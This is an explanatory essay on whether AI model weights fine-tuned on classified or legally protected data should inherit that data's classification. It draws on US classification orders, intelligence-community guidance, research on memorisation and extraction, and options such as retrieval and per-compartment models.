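# Should model weights inherit the security classification of their training data?

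## How documents are classified and what a weights file holds

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves. They are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file copies the model. Government agencies, hospitals, publishers and laboratories all hold data that others may not freely see or use. When a developer trains a model on such data, the question is whether the weights file counts as containing that data. The answer determines who may hold the file, which computers may run it and whether anyone may publish it.

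Suppose an intelligence office takes an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), trains it further on ten thousand reports marked Secret, and saves the result. The new file is the same size as the original. It contains billions of slightly changed numbers and no readable sentences from the reports. Before the office can send the file anywhere, someone must still give it a classification marking.

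Such work is under way. In AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*, Brandon Stackpole, a US Army programme manager, describes how engineers first train a general model on unclassified military text, then move it to a network with no internet connection and train it on large libraries of classified data. Cleared analysts then correct and rank its answers. Scale AI spent a year adapting Meta's open-weight Llama 3 for military and intelligence users, who were trying it out in classified environments by November 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024). Commercial models from the leading companies now run on the Pentagon's classified systems too, Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*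 (2026) gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to start joint exchanges of AI data and models "accessible across multiple enclaves", which are separately secured parts of a network. A model file that moves between enclaves needs a marking that both sides accept.

### Levels, markings and need-to-know

The United States classifies most of its secrets under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order sets three levels according to the harm that officials could reasonably expect from disclosure: Confidential for "damage" to national security, Secret for "serious damage", and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe that damage. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) gives disclosure of significant military plans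 as an example for Secret, and loss of life or an armed attack on the country or its allies as examples for Top Secret. Under the order, an official with significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one, and information stays unclassified if there is significant doubt about whether to classify it at all.

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information needs protection. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with written authority may make it. Pentagon officials with this authority record their decisions in classification guides, which give the classification level of each sensitive element of a programme and how long the classification lasts.

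Everyone else who works with the material classifies derivatively. An analyst who summarises a Secret cable in a memo carries the cable's marking over to the memo, without judging afresh what damage disclosure could do. Under the White House order, derivative classification means reusing classified information, whether by incorporating, paraphrasing, restating or "generating in new form", and giving the result a marking that matches its source. If the analyst uses several sources, she lists them all and applies the longest classification period among them. She also marks each portion of the memo separately, so that readers can tell the Secret paragraphs from the rest, and where possible moves a small classified part into an addendum so that the remainder can circulate. Whether weights inherit a classification depends largely on whether training a model counts as generating classified information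 in new form.

Harmless pieces of information can also reveal a secret when combined. Fuel deliveries to a port, a leave calendar and a notice to shipping might each be public, but together reveal the date a fleet sails. Under the rule on classification by compilation, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that none reveals alone and that would itself qualify for classification. A model trained on millions of documents may draw such connections even if none of those documents was classified.

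Under the White House order, a person may see classified information only with an official finding of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know, meaning that the person requires the specific information for a lawful government task. A clearance alone therefore doesn't entitle someone to every file at its level. The order defines access broadly, as "the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information", so someone who could look at a file but never does still has access to it. A few senior officials may set up special access programs, which restrict exceptionally vulnerable information to a small group. Intelligence agencies also divide their secrets into compartments to limit who can see them.

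Compartments are hard to maintain when one model has learned from material in many of them. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the data company Unstructured, gives the example of an analyst who works on Iraq and should not read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology. If the agency trains one assistant on all its files and gives it to every analyst, Raymond says, "compartmentalization goes out the window". Marking the assistant Top Secret would not help, since the Iraq analyst may well hold a Top Secret clearance.

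Controlled unclassified information ranks below the classified levels. It is material that agencies must protect under law, regulation or government-wide policy, for instance to guard people's privacy. The White House's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010) created a single programme for it across the government.

Executive Order 13526 covers only information that the government owns, produces, has others produce for it, or controls. It does not cover a novelist's book or a private hospital's records, even if their owners want to protect them. It also does not cover a virology paper from a university with no government ties. A separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act, covers certain nuclear information.

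Markings are the main way to tell holders what protection information needs, according to *Marking Classified Information*, a training aid from CDSE, the Pentagon's security school. But one disk holds thousands of files with different markings, so security staff handle the whole machine at the level of the most sensitive data on it. A blog post from Canisius, a university in Buffalo, New York, applies this practice to language models. It says that if a model on a Secret network gives a Top Secret answer, the model itself becomes Top Secret, and its operators must take it offline immediately and clean the machine.

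Official guidance on AI has so far dealt with inputs and outputs. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises that an AI system's output should in general carry the same classification as its input data. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system from within the National Archives, confirmed in a March 2026 notice to agencies that the existing orders govern AI systems (ISOO, 2026). The notice forbids staff to enter classified or controlled information into a system without the proper accreditation, but it does not explain how to mark a model trained on such information.

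### What training puts into the weights

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Between input and output lies a long chain of arithmetic, and the weights are the numbers in that arithmetic. Training sets them by trial and correction. The training program feeds the model a passage and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then looks up which token really came next and computes a penalty, the loss:

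L = −log p

Here p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is about 4.6 if that probability was 1%, and about 0.01 if it was 99%. The program works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. According to NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, large language models' training data can run to trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised set of data. It changes the weights by the same kind of steps, but it costs far less than building a model because it starts from a finished one.

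This procedure does not store documents as separate records, but it also does not prevent the model from memorising them, which means encoding particular training text so that the model can reproduce it. The loss falls when the model learns a general pattern, such as that the name of a port often follows "the frigate docked at". It also falls when the model learns the port and the captain's name from one particular report. The pattern helps on thousands of passages and the detail on only one, but a model with billions of weights has room for both. Recovering memorised text from the model is called extraction.

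*What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?* describes how even a narrow classifier, such as a model that sorts people by gender, learns features of its data that are unrelated to its task. The paper argues that the model can leak these features. An agency therefore cannot assume that its fine-tuned model holds only style and general knowledge. Researchers have to measure how much a particular model has memorised.

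Weights also can't be portion-marked, because they have no separate paragraphs to mark. Training on each Secret report adjusted a great many numbers, which also encode English grammar and whatever else the model learned. A person classifying a memo can move a sensitive paragraph into an addendum, but there is no comparable way to remove one report from a finished model.

Engineers can avoid some of the difficulty by keeping classified information out of the weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, as German describes it, the assistant searches a secure library that the analyst may read, passes what it finds to a commercial model on a secure server, and often deletes the exchange when the session ends. The weights never change. Stackpole's AFCEA article describes a system that combines retrieval with training on classified material. The model trains on classified libraries, but the system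 around it requires it to find and cite a document before it answers. Someone who copied the weights could run the model without that requirement.

Weights can also change after release. An "open AI system" in ISOO's sense (not the same as an open-weight model) keeps adapting to what its users enter and may update its internal parameters. Such a model could start with no secrets and acquire them through use.

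### Holding a model and querying one

Most people who use a commercial model never have a copy of it. They send text to the company's servers through a web page or a programming interface and get text back. The company can watch for misuse, refuse requests, fix faults quickly or close an account.

A person who holds the weights avoids all of that. They can run the model on their own machine as often as they like, without being monitored. NTIA notes that they can also fine-tune it to remove its safeguards and share the altered version. The developer cannot recall the weights. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution.

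Holders of the weights can also read the internal activity that a given sentence sets off in the model, and calculate exactly how the output responds to small changes. *LeakBoost* (2026) notes that this typically gives stronger signals for membership inference, judging from a model whether a given record was in its training data. Outsiders often get very little information. According to *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026), many commercial services do not even return the probabilities behind their answers.

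Researchers disagree about how much access to the weights helps an attacker. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best attack depends mainly on the model's loss, so queries alone work nearly as well as full access. This holds when the service reveals enough to estimate the loss. A host can withhold that information, but anyone who has the weights can always compute the loss.

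The office with ten thousand reports has an added worry because the model it started from is public. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) treats the original model as the best baseline for a fine-tuned one, since the difference between them best isolates the effects of fine-tuning. Anyone who obtained the office's weights file could make that comparison.

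Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the trained weights are probably an attacker's most immediate target. It adds that many people end up with access to the weights because building a large model takes so many teams.

### Four possible rules

An official who marks the file too low risks giving an adversary a plan or a source's name, and correcting the marking later cannot undo the disclosure. Marking it too high does damage that is harder to see. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) cites a memorandum in which the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, complains that wrong classifications trap "vital data in stovepipes", and a notice in which the Air Force admits to high error rates and frequent over-classification. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank,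 adds that over-classified information may never reach the allies who need it. Models pose a further problem. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, told German, "Feed it enough, it knows too much", but a model fed too little cannot do its job.

Under the inheritance rule, weights take the highest classification found in their training data. The office's file is Secret, and one stray Top Secret report would make it Top Secret. Security staff already treat disks this way, and the rule requires no testing. If the weights reveal nothing classified, the rule still confines a useful model to a few networks and requires a separate model for every group with different access rights. In *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024), four job roles, each with four clearance levels and an unclassified level, need twenty separately trained components. *DOMBA* (2024)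 tries to avoid a separate model for every group by training two models on different restricted documents and blending their answers to hide information that only one of them has learned. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes a single published file whose restricted abilities appear only when a secret key rearranges the weights.

The access rule is narrower because it counts weights as containing the data only if someone could realistically extract it. The office would have specialists attack the model and would mark the file according to what they recovered. This could spare many harmless models from classification, but it could also clear a model that is vulnerable to an extraction method nobody had thought of at the time of the test. By the time someone discovers the method, copies of the weights may be anywhere.

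The output rule applies markings and controls only to what the model produces. An analyst would treat each answer like any other new memo, and the weights could move between offices without special controls. The danger is theft or careless copying, because anyone who obtains the weights has the whole model and can query it without limit.

The capability rule controls weights by what the model can do, regardless of its training data. It can restrict a model that learned something dangerous entirely from public sources, which the inheritance rule would not. But it would not restrict a model of modest ability that had memorised an informant's name, and if officials set the capability threshold too low, they would restrict models whose skills anyone could learn from library books.

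## The Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data

When a user gives a secret document to one of the commercial models on the Pentagon's classified systems, the model processes the text without changing its weights. In March 2026, James O'Donnell reported in MIT Technology Review that the Pentagon also planned to have AI companies train versions of their models on classified data. The companies would train copies of their commercial models in data centres accredited for classified projects, and the government would still own the data. Officials wanted to try the training on unclassified data first. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes the resulting models as separate versions made specifically for military use.

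The news drew immediate criticism, according to German, and the Pentagon has not publicly announced that such training has begun. Its choice of suppliers has since changed. Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon refused. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Vincent and other reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September 2026. Michael wants several models available at once because the leading company changes so often.

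If the Pentagon had trained a copy of Anthropic's model on Secret reports before the two sides fell out, the resulting weights file would have combined the company's most valuable property with whatever the model had memorised from the reports. Anthropic could not take the file back to its own servers if it were Secret, but could ask for its return, including any memorised text, if it were unclassified. The government's ownership of the data would not resolve this, because the dispute would be over the weights. A department that changes models often would also accumulate retired weights files, and would have to mark each one with a classification before storing or destroying it.

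To see how the existing rules would apply, suppose the intelligence office with ten thousand Secret reports fine-tunes an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters (individual weights). The reports average about a thousand tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total. At two bytes per weight, the fine-tuned file takes up 14 gigabytes, while the reports would take up roughly 40 megabytes as plain text. The model has 700 weights for every token of secret text, which is plenty of room to memorise, but only experiments like those researchers have run on published books can show how much it keeps.

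### Does training generate classified information in new form?

Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, has no clause on model weights, so an official has to work from its broad definitions. The order counts documentary material as information "regardless of its physical form", and any recorded information as a document, whatever the medium. A weights file is therefore not exempt just because it consists of numbers. A compressed archive of classified reports is also unreadable until a program unpacks it, but it is still classified.

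The office's file is also government information, as the order requires, because government staff made it and keep it, but the public model they started from is not government information. Likewise, a company's commercial model on its own servers would remain outside the order, while the trained copy in a government data centre would be covered.

Derivative classification is harder to apply because it depends on whether training restates classified information or generates it "in new form". Training arguably does, since every report helped set the model's weights and the model can produce sentences that restate the reports. But the definition requires classified *information* to reappear, and training can change a model without passing any on. The office's model might learn only that reports open with a date and use short sentences, and no official ever classified those habits. Similarly,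 an analyst who has read Secret cables for ten years can write an unclassified article, which becomes Secret only if she includes Secret information.

Word-for-word memorisation is easier to settle. The order excludes "duplication or reproduction" from derivative classification, because a copy keeps the classification of its original. If someone can recover a Secret paragraph from the weights, the weights hold a copy of it, and that copy is Secret. If the model can give the captain's name and the port in different words, it is restating the report. On the most defensible reading of the order, weights are classified to the extent that they hold recoverable classified information, and training on such information doesn't by itself prove that they do.

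This reading is close to the access rule. It requires the office to determine whether its file contains the reports, which it may be unable to do. The order's instruction to classify lower when in doubt doesn't resolve this, because it concerns original classification and the reports already have their classification. The order sets no presumption about whether the file contains them.

eCFR's *Identification and Markings*, a section of the federal regulations, covers databases that assemble a page in response to a user's query. If the system can determine the correct marking for each page, it must display that marking. If it cannot, the default is the highest classification level of any information in the database, with a warning that parts may be classified lower or unclassified. A fine-tuned model resembles the second kind of system because it generates text on request and cannot reliably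 identify which sentences came from Secret reports. By this analogy, the office would mark the model file and all the model's answers Secret.

The analogy is imperfect, because a database contains its highest-level record, whereas a model may have kept little or nothing of a given report. It is still a sensible starting point for the office, because the regulation also deals with material whose sensitive parts staff cannot separate from the rest. The office could then lower the marking if tests supported it.

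The same regulation bars an analyst from using an answer that carries the default marking as a source for derivative classification. If she puts the model's claim about a port into a memo, she has to find the original report or the relevant classification guide and take the marking from there.

The file is easier to mark than its contents suggest. Under federal regulations (eCFR), if staff cannot attach a marking to classified material, whoever created it gives every holder written instructions for protecting it. The office would also have to attach a list of the file's ten thousand sources and use the longest classification period among them. Information that would clearly reveal a human source is marked 50X1-HUM and needs no declassification date. If the training set included one such report, the whole 14-gigabyte file would have no declassification date.

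Other restrictions could carry over in the same way. An agency can require other agencies to get its permission before passing on its information. Information from a foreign government must keep its original marking or receive an equivalent American one, and the order presumes that disclosing it without authorisation causes damage. If fifty of the reports came from an ally, the office would have to ask whether the ally's conditions applied to the whole model. Material about Americans would be subject to separate intelligence rules, and nuclear weapons data to the Atomic Energy Act.

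### Can a model rank higher than everything it learned from?

A model trained only on unclassified material can become classified by compilation if it reveals something like a fleet's sailing date. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) reserves this decision for an official with original classification authority. ISOO's *Classified National Security Information (CNSI) Guidance* lists a 2017 notice on when a compilation of unclassified information needs an original classification decision.

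The office's reports are different because they are all already Secret. The order defines a compilation as an aggregation of "preexisting unclassified items", so its compilation clause cannot make a collection of Secret reports Top Secret.

The reports could still reveal something more sensitive together than apart. One might give the dates an unnamed informant travelled, and another might list the guests at a conference on those dates. If a classification guide already lists the informant's identity as Top Secret, staff can apply the guide to any text that reveals it. Otherwise, an official with the authority to classify information as Top Secret can make a new decision. That official must be able to identify or describe the damage disclosure would cause, so they must know roughly what the combination reveals.

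This condition is hard to meet for a language model. Nobody has a list of the connections that the office's model could draw, so nobody can describe the damage from most of them. The order therefore provides no basis for a policy of marking every large model one level above its training data. An official can decide whether to classify a particular answer once someone has seen it. If a contractor or employee without classification authority comes across the connection first, the order requires that person to protect the information and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

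A model may also matter here because it can combine information quickly. A person with access to all ten thousand reports could find the informant by reading them, but might need months. Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, who led the Pentagon's task force on generative AI, similarly said in DefenseScoop's February 2024 article *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* that adding up unclassified facts was already a problem before generative AI, and that the models worsen it through their speed and the amount of information they can reach. The order's test is what a compilation reveals, regardless of how quickly someone can find it. An official applying it might therefore treat the model and the pile of reports alike, even though an adversary would much rather steal the model.

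Another difficulty Lugo raised is that a reader may be unable to tell whether an answer that looks secret is real. The office's model might name an informant who doesn't exist. Security staff would have to check the answer against the reports to know whether it had disclosed anything, and they would have good reason to protect it until then.

### The missing guide

A classification guide for language models could have settled much of this. The Pentagon set up Lugo's group, Task Force Lima, in August 2023 within its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Lugo told DefenseScoop that the guide was one of the products the group had to finish before claiming "mission complete". The task force was also helping an interagency team write guidelines for the rest of the government.

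CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), published that December, recommended closing the task force as an independent unit and did not mention the guide. The work it assigned to other offices included research on "classification by aggregation". No public version of the guide seems to have appeared since. The department may have written one and kept it secret, in which case companies and researchers outside the classified system cannot consult it.

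DoD (2025), the Department of Defense's July 2025 guide to managing cyber risk in AI systems, does not address differences in classification, except to refer users of compartmented intelligence to existing policies. Several of its instructions are still relevant to the office's file. Under the guide, records of where the training data came from should help staff categorise the finished system. Data security plans should cover the risks of aggregation, and the people writing them should consult classification authorities and data owners. The guide also recommends reviewing a system's outputs, at least whenever its authorisation is up for renewal, to see whether the system belongs in a different category.

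Its clearest treatment of weights is in the passage on disposal. Because AI systems have had contact with so much data, staff must sanitise or destroy the systems' parts so that sensitive material does not leave the department's control. The listed parts include the model's weights, test results, software containers and web applications. A list this broad shows only that the department treats weights as something that might contain training data, not that they do.

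The same DoD guide also advises teams to keep models in a secure catalogue where others can find them, apply them to new missions or fine-tune them further. If another unit takes the office's model from the catalogue and trains it on its own reports, the new model may still hold text from the office's training data, and the second unit's records might not show that. A marking that stays with the weights would warn the new user.

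ISOO's March 2026 notice would not prevent the training. It bans putting classified information into systems connected to the internet, to infrastructure the agency does not control, or to any environment not accredited for such material, but the data centres in O'Donnell's account are accredited. ISOO also advises agencies to bring together their technology, security and classification staff and update their own policies. An agency could follow this advice and still not know how to mark the trained model. The notice is the only one ISOO had published by November 2026 whose title mentions AI.

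The NSA-led guidance of 2025 also works better for documents than for weights. It generally gives an output the same classification as its input, so if an analyst gives a model a Secret report to summarize, the summary is Secret. But suppose she asks a model fine-tuned on Secret reports an unclassified question, such as which ships visited a port in May. If only her question counts as the input, the answer is unclassified even when it repeats a Secret report. If the training data count too, every answer is Secret, including corrections to her grammar.

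Under the White House order, two officials could decide what "generating in new form" means for weights. ISOO's director can issue marking directives that bind every agency, and the attorney general must interpret the order if an agency head or ISOO's director asks. Until one of them settles the question, each agency has to decide for itself, and two agencies that exchange a model may disagree about its marking.

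### Leaks between people with clearances

Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told O'Donnell that the larger danger of training AI models on secret data lies inside the government, where departments with different access rights might share one model. A model that had learned an operative's name could reveal it to an office with no right to know it. Most discussion of the subject focuses instead on foreign spies or careless companies. The government has long experience isolating classified networks from outsiders, but controlling what each person on those networks can learn from a single model is a newer problem.

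Suppose two hundred analysts share the office's model. All of them hold Secret clearances, but each may read only about five hundred of the ten thousand reports. A document server checks an analyst's name against a list each time she opens a file. The model's weights contain no separate files to check, so she can ask about the other 9,500 reports as easily as about her own. Under the order's broad definition of access, every analyst arguably has access to anything the model could reveal in answer to a question, even if she never asks it.

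Brian Raymond, the former CIA analyst, gave German an example of such a question, in which an analyst asks for the real names of all the agency's informants in an Asian country. Today, someone who wanted that list would have to open many files, and the server would record each access. A model's answer might combine details from several reports without citing them, so investigators would struggle to work out which reports had leaked.

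German's article goes further and says that the right prompt could reveal the contents of any confidential file used in training. That is too strong as a general claim, because models retain some texts better than others. But a single leaked name can endanger an informant. Emily Harding's complaint that a model trained on large amounts of data "knows too much" applies even if the model has not retained most of the reports, because the office does not know which ones it has retained.

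A model told to refuse certain questions still contains the information. The office could also put a filter between the model and the analyst, but the filter would need to detect a secret in any wording and apply each analyst's access permissions. Building it would mean solving much of the access problem again outside the model.

### Separate models, searchable libraries and blended answers

The most direct remedy is to train a separate model for each group of people with the same access rights. An analyst then uses a model trained only on reports she may read, and the model can be marked in the ordinary way. If access in the office depended only on the three classification levels, three rounds of fine-tuning would be enough.

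Training a separate model for each combination of compartments would be expensive. Ten compartments that an analyst may or may not be allowed to see produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. No analyst would hold most of these combinations, but the office would still need a new model whenever it gave an analyst a new one, and staff would have to retrain several models when one report changed compartment. Each model would also learn from less material. The company architecture with twenty separately trained components has the same problem on a smaller scale.

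Engineers could reduce the work by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small add-on file, called an adapter, for each compartment. The system would load only the adapters that a user may see. The office could mark each adapter according to the reports it was trained on and leave the original model unclassified. It would still have to consider what two adapters might reveal when loaded together.

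Retrieval avoids training on the reports by looking up passages in a library that the analyst is allowed to read. In the running example, the 7-billion-parameter model stays as the office downloaded it, so its weights contain no Secret text. The server still handles Secret text and has to be protected accordingly. If a report moves to another compartment, staff change one permission.

Retrieval also fits the marking rules. Each retrieved passage comes from a report with its own classification, so the analyst can cite that report in her memo and carry over its marking. Such systems are already common. According to German, 14,000 teams in 27 government agencies subscribe to Ask Sage, whose software lets commercial models answer from restricted data without being trained on it.

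The office would lose some benefits of training by using retrieval instead. A retrieval system gives the model a small selection of text with each question, and a pattern spread thinly across three thousand reports may never appear in one selection. The model also doesn't learn the office's abbreviations and habits of phrase. German describes fluency in an organisation's language and the discovery of unexpected connections as the attractions of training on its files. Those connections also create the problem of aggregation, so an agency that trains a model to find them should expect to have to classify some of them. Retrieval can create the same problem if an analyst is allowed to search a large enough library.

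A third approach trains on restricted documents and tries to enforce the access limits in the model's answers. DOMBA combines the next-word probabilities of two models trained on different documents, using an average that stays close to the lower one. Suppose one model was trained on a report naming an informant and gives the name a 90% probability as the next word, while the other was not and gives it 0.01%. An ordinary average would be about 45%. The harmonic mean, an average of the kind DOMBA uses, is about 0.02%, so the name is very unlikely to appear. Phrases that both models learned keep their high probabilities. In DOMBA's evaluation, the combined system was about as useful as one without the protection.

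That result is encouraging for general language but less so for intelligence work. The method suppresses a fact that only one model has learned, even when the analyst asking is entitled to it. The reports must also be divided well, because an informant whose name appears in both halves gets no protection. And the method protects information only when the two models run together. A thief who copied the files could query either model alone, so the office would still have to guard both as Secret.

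Retrieval is therefore the better default for facts that only some analysts are allowed to know. Training makes more sense for material that all of the model's users are allowed to read, such as a shared manual or a set of reports from a single compartment. An agency can combine the two by training the model on the shared material to teach it vocabulary and keeping names, dates and places in the retrieval library.

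### The price of marking too high

If the office marks its model Secret, it gives up some uses. More than a million people have signed on to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, but German reported in April 2026 that it handled only unclassified work. A model that had learned only summary formatting from the reports could help many of those users, but a Secret marking would keep it from them. The marking would also slow sharing with allies. Josh Wallin, who worries about secrets being withheld from coalition partners, told Lawrence that the vast majority of information probably isn't sensitive enough for a wrong marking to matter much.

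An official told Vincent anonymously that, with a commercial model at home, they could do in twenty minutes what took four hours on government systems. Most of that gap came from missing features, such as tools for building agents, which a lower marking would not add. Still, restricting a model to fewer networks means more people have to work without it.

Unnecessary secrecy also harms the public. Lauren Harper argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* that overclassification keeps citizens and lawmakers from learning whether the government acts lawfully and spends money well. A classified model would be harder for outside researchers to test for errors or bias. Under the order, officials who knowingly or negligently classify information against its terms can face sanctions, as can those who disclose secrets. Authorised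 holders who think a marking is wrong may challenge it, and agencies must protect them from retaliation.

Anyone challenging the office's marking would need to test whether attacks on the model can extract its classified training data. If a thorough test recovered nothing, the office would have grounds to lower the marking for use inside the government, where it can recall the weights if someone later finds a better attack. Publishing the weights would require much stronger evidence because nobody could recall them.

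The Pentagon may soon be able to mark individual answers more precisely. Its pilot uses an Air Force system, the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), which the deputy defence secretary wants to make the single reference for all the department's original classification decisions. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported its rollout in November. If ACME could reliably compare a model's answer with those decisions, the office would have the mechanism that the database regulation calls for and would no longer need to mark every answer Secret by default. But Wallin warned Lawrence that an automated system could misclassify information faster than people do. Even if every answer were labelled correctly, the office would still have to protect its 14-gigabyte file, and anything still recoverable from it, as before.

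## The intelligence agencies' rule for models fine-tuned on protected data

Intelligence agencies' files often mention Americans, and rules separate from classification limit how long an agency may keep that information, who may search it and who may receive it. These rules protect the people named in the files, so they apply whether or not the files are classified. In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, released interim guidance by government lawyers on how the rules apply to AI models. Under the guidance, an agency that buys a model has generally not collected the model's training data. An agency that fine-tunes a model on its own protected data must follow the rules for that data, and some of those rules may also apply to the finished model.

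The rules come from Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981. Under section 2.3, agencies may collect, retain or disseminate information about US persons only under procedures that each agency's head writes and the attorney general approves (CIA, *Executive Order 12333 United States Intelligence Activities*, 2023). US persons are citizens, permanent residents, and most American companies and associations. Lawyers call the procedures the Attorney General guidelines. As Tal Feldman explains in *The Collection Fallacy* (2026), an agency has generally "collected" information once it receives it. From then on, it must minimise identifying details, keep the data only as long as necessary and tightly control who else gets it.

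Lawyers call data under these guidelines "covered information", and it overlaps only partly with classified information. A Secret report on a foreign harbour may not be covered, because it may not mention any Americans. A list of American phone subscribers would be covered even if it were unclassified.

### Buying a model

According to the *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance Regarding the Acquisition and Use* (2024), as copied in the online archive AGORA, acquiring a model "does not, by itself, generally constitute 'collection' of the training data". If it did, an agency that bought a commercial model would immediately take on duties towards millions of Americans, because these models learn from web text full of personal details.

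An agency acquires a model if it hosts the model or gets access to it on terms different from the public's. An office that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on government servers has acquired it. Whether the agency has also collected the training data depends mainly on whether it can reach the data in its original form, directly or by reverse-engineering the model, and whether it has the authorisation and intent to do so. If a vendor delivered the training set along with the model and analysts planned to search it, the agency would be collecting the data. If the agency only runs the model, it probably isn't collecting the data, even if a skilled engineer could recover some of the text.

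This rule adds a condition about intent to the access rule. The condition suits a law that restrains the government, because such a law limits what officials set out to learn about people. It would be useless for protecting secrets, because the theft of a model by someone with no authorisation to read its training data matters whatever the thief intended.

The guidance also applies something like the output rule to a model's answers. Suppose an analyst asks a purchased model for an American engineer's home address, which the agency does not have. Reading the answer on the screen is not collection. If the analyst copies, saves or uses it, the lawyers presume the agency has collected it, and the usual duties follow. An answer that only repeats what the agency already holds is not a new collection, but the existing restrictions on keeping and sharing that information still apply. The lawyers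 also want agencies to look for ways to mark Americans' information in a model's answers, so that overseers can trace it to the model and the activity that produced it.

### Fine-tuning a model

The lawyers distinguish modifying a model, which changes its weights, from augmenting it, which connects it to outside data or tools without changing the weights. An agency that does either with covered information must comply with its Attorney General guidelines, including, "where applicable", the rules on how it may use, query, retain and disseminate that information. The agency also needs an authorised purpose and must settle the legal position before it starts. Using data obtained under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the law on court-approved surveillance, also requires coordination with the Justice Department and ODNI.

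The lawyers write that rules about searching data "may also apply to prompts" if they applied to the data used in training. Their example is a model fine-tuned on data that an agency collected under Executive Order 12333, where they write that the order's querying rules "would apply".

Suppose that 300 of the ten thousand Secret reports held by the office in the earlier example mention Americans. The office collects nothing when it downloads its open-weight model. Fine-tuning the model on the reports changes the weights only slightly, but afterward an analyst may need a documented reason to ask the model about one of those Americans.

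The contrast is understandable because the office never held the data behind the downloaded model, so it was unclear whether acquiring the model meant collecting that data. The office had already collected its own reports, and one would not expect its duties toward them to lapse because an engineer trained a model on them. The guidance leaves open whether the new weights are themselves a retained copy of the 300 reports.

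### Feldman's objections

Feldman, a law student at Yale, reads the guidance to mean that a fine-tuned model inherits the legal status of its training data, so an agency must treat the model like a database holding all the covered records. Feldman thinks this requirement is unworkable and goes through the Defense Department's guidelines to show why.

The department may keep unevaluated information about US persons for at most five years. The agency can delete an expired document from a database, but the only reliable way to remove its influence from a model's weights is to retrain the model without it. (A later section covers the problems with other methods.) One expired document could therefore force the agency to discard the whole model.

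The dissemination rules allow the department to share such information only with people who need it and have the right training. Before the department shares a large volume of unevaluated data, senior leaders must certify that a smaller amount would not be enough. If the model counts as the data, everyone who uses it needs the right to see every one of the possibly millions of documents in the training set, even if the model never repeats any of them. An agency also can't share a smaller amount of a model, as it could with a dataset.

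Searches of unevaluated data must be relevant to the mission, narrowly tailored and backed by a written justification. Feldman objects that a search requires stored records, whereas a prompted model generates text from statistical patterns. The Privacy Act creates a further difficulty if a model counts as a "system of records", because the agency would then have to let people find out whether the model held a record about them, get an intelligible copy and ask for corrections. Individuals can sue under both that act and FISA.

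On this account, a cautious agency lawyer will steer colleagues away from fine-tuning. They can instead buy a finished model, but they usually cannot inspect its training data, and its supplier may have other priorities. They can also use retrieval, which Feldman considers slower and possibly less fluent than a model trained for the work. Feldman objects that the guidance replaces a manageable privacy risk with a security risk that is harder to manage.

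Feldman proposes a safe harbour that would exempt an agency from the full rules if it met certain conditions. The agency would have to show that its model does not memorise its training data, put the model through rigorous red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it fail) and filter personal details out of its answers. In the longer term, Feldman wants the Attorney General guidelines to distinguish storing a document from learning from it.

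### How far the text supports the objections

The words "where applicable" allow a narrower reading. The rules in the disputed sentence govern the retention and dissemination "of the covered information", and the sentence does not mention retaining or disseminating the model. On the narrower reading, the office must apply the rules to its 300 reports, but to the weights only to the extent that they still contain the reports.

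Feldman anticipates this argument and rejects it in a footnote, saying that "must comply" is mandatory and "where applicable" qualifies only the list of examples that follows. But the rules that cause the trouble, on retention, querying and dissemination, are in that list, so the qualification covers them. Feldman makes a better point in predicting that a risk-averse general counsel will read the duty broadly and the exception narrowly, whatever the grammar permits. That may well be right, and clearer wording would fix the problem without changing the underlying guidelines.

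Feldman's argument about prompts is stronger. In the lawyers' own example, the querying rules apply because of what the model was trained on, and nobody has to show that it memorised anything. The example therefore applies the inheritance rule to the use of the model.

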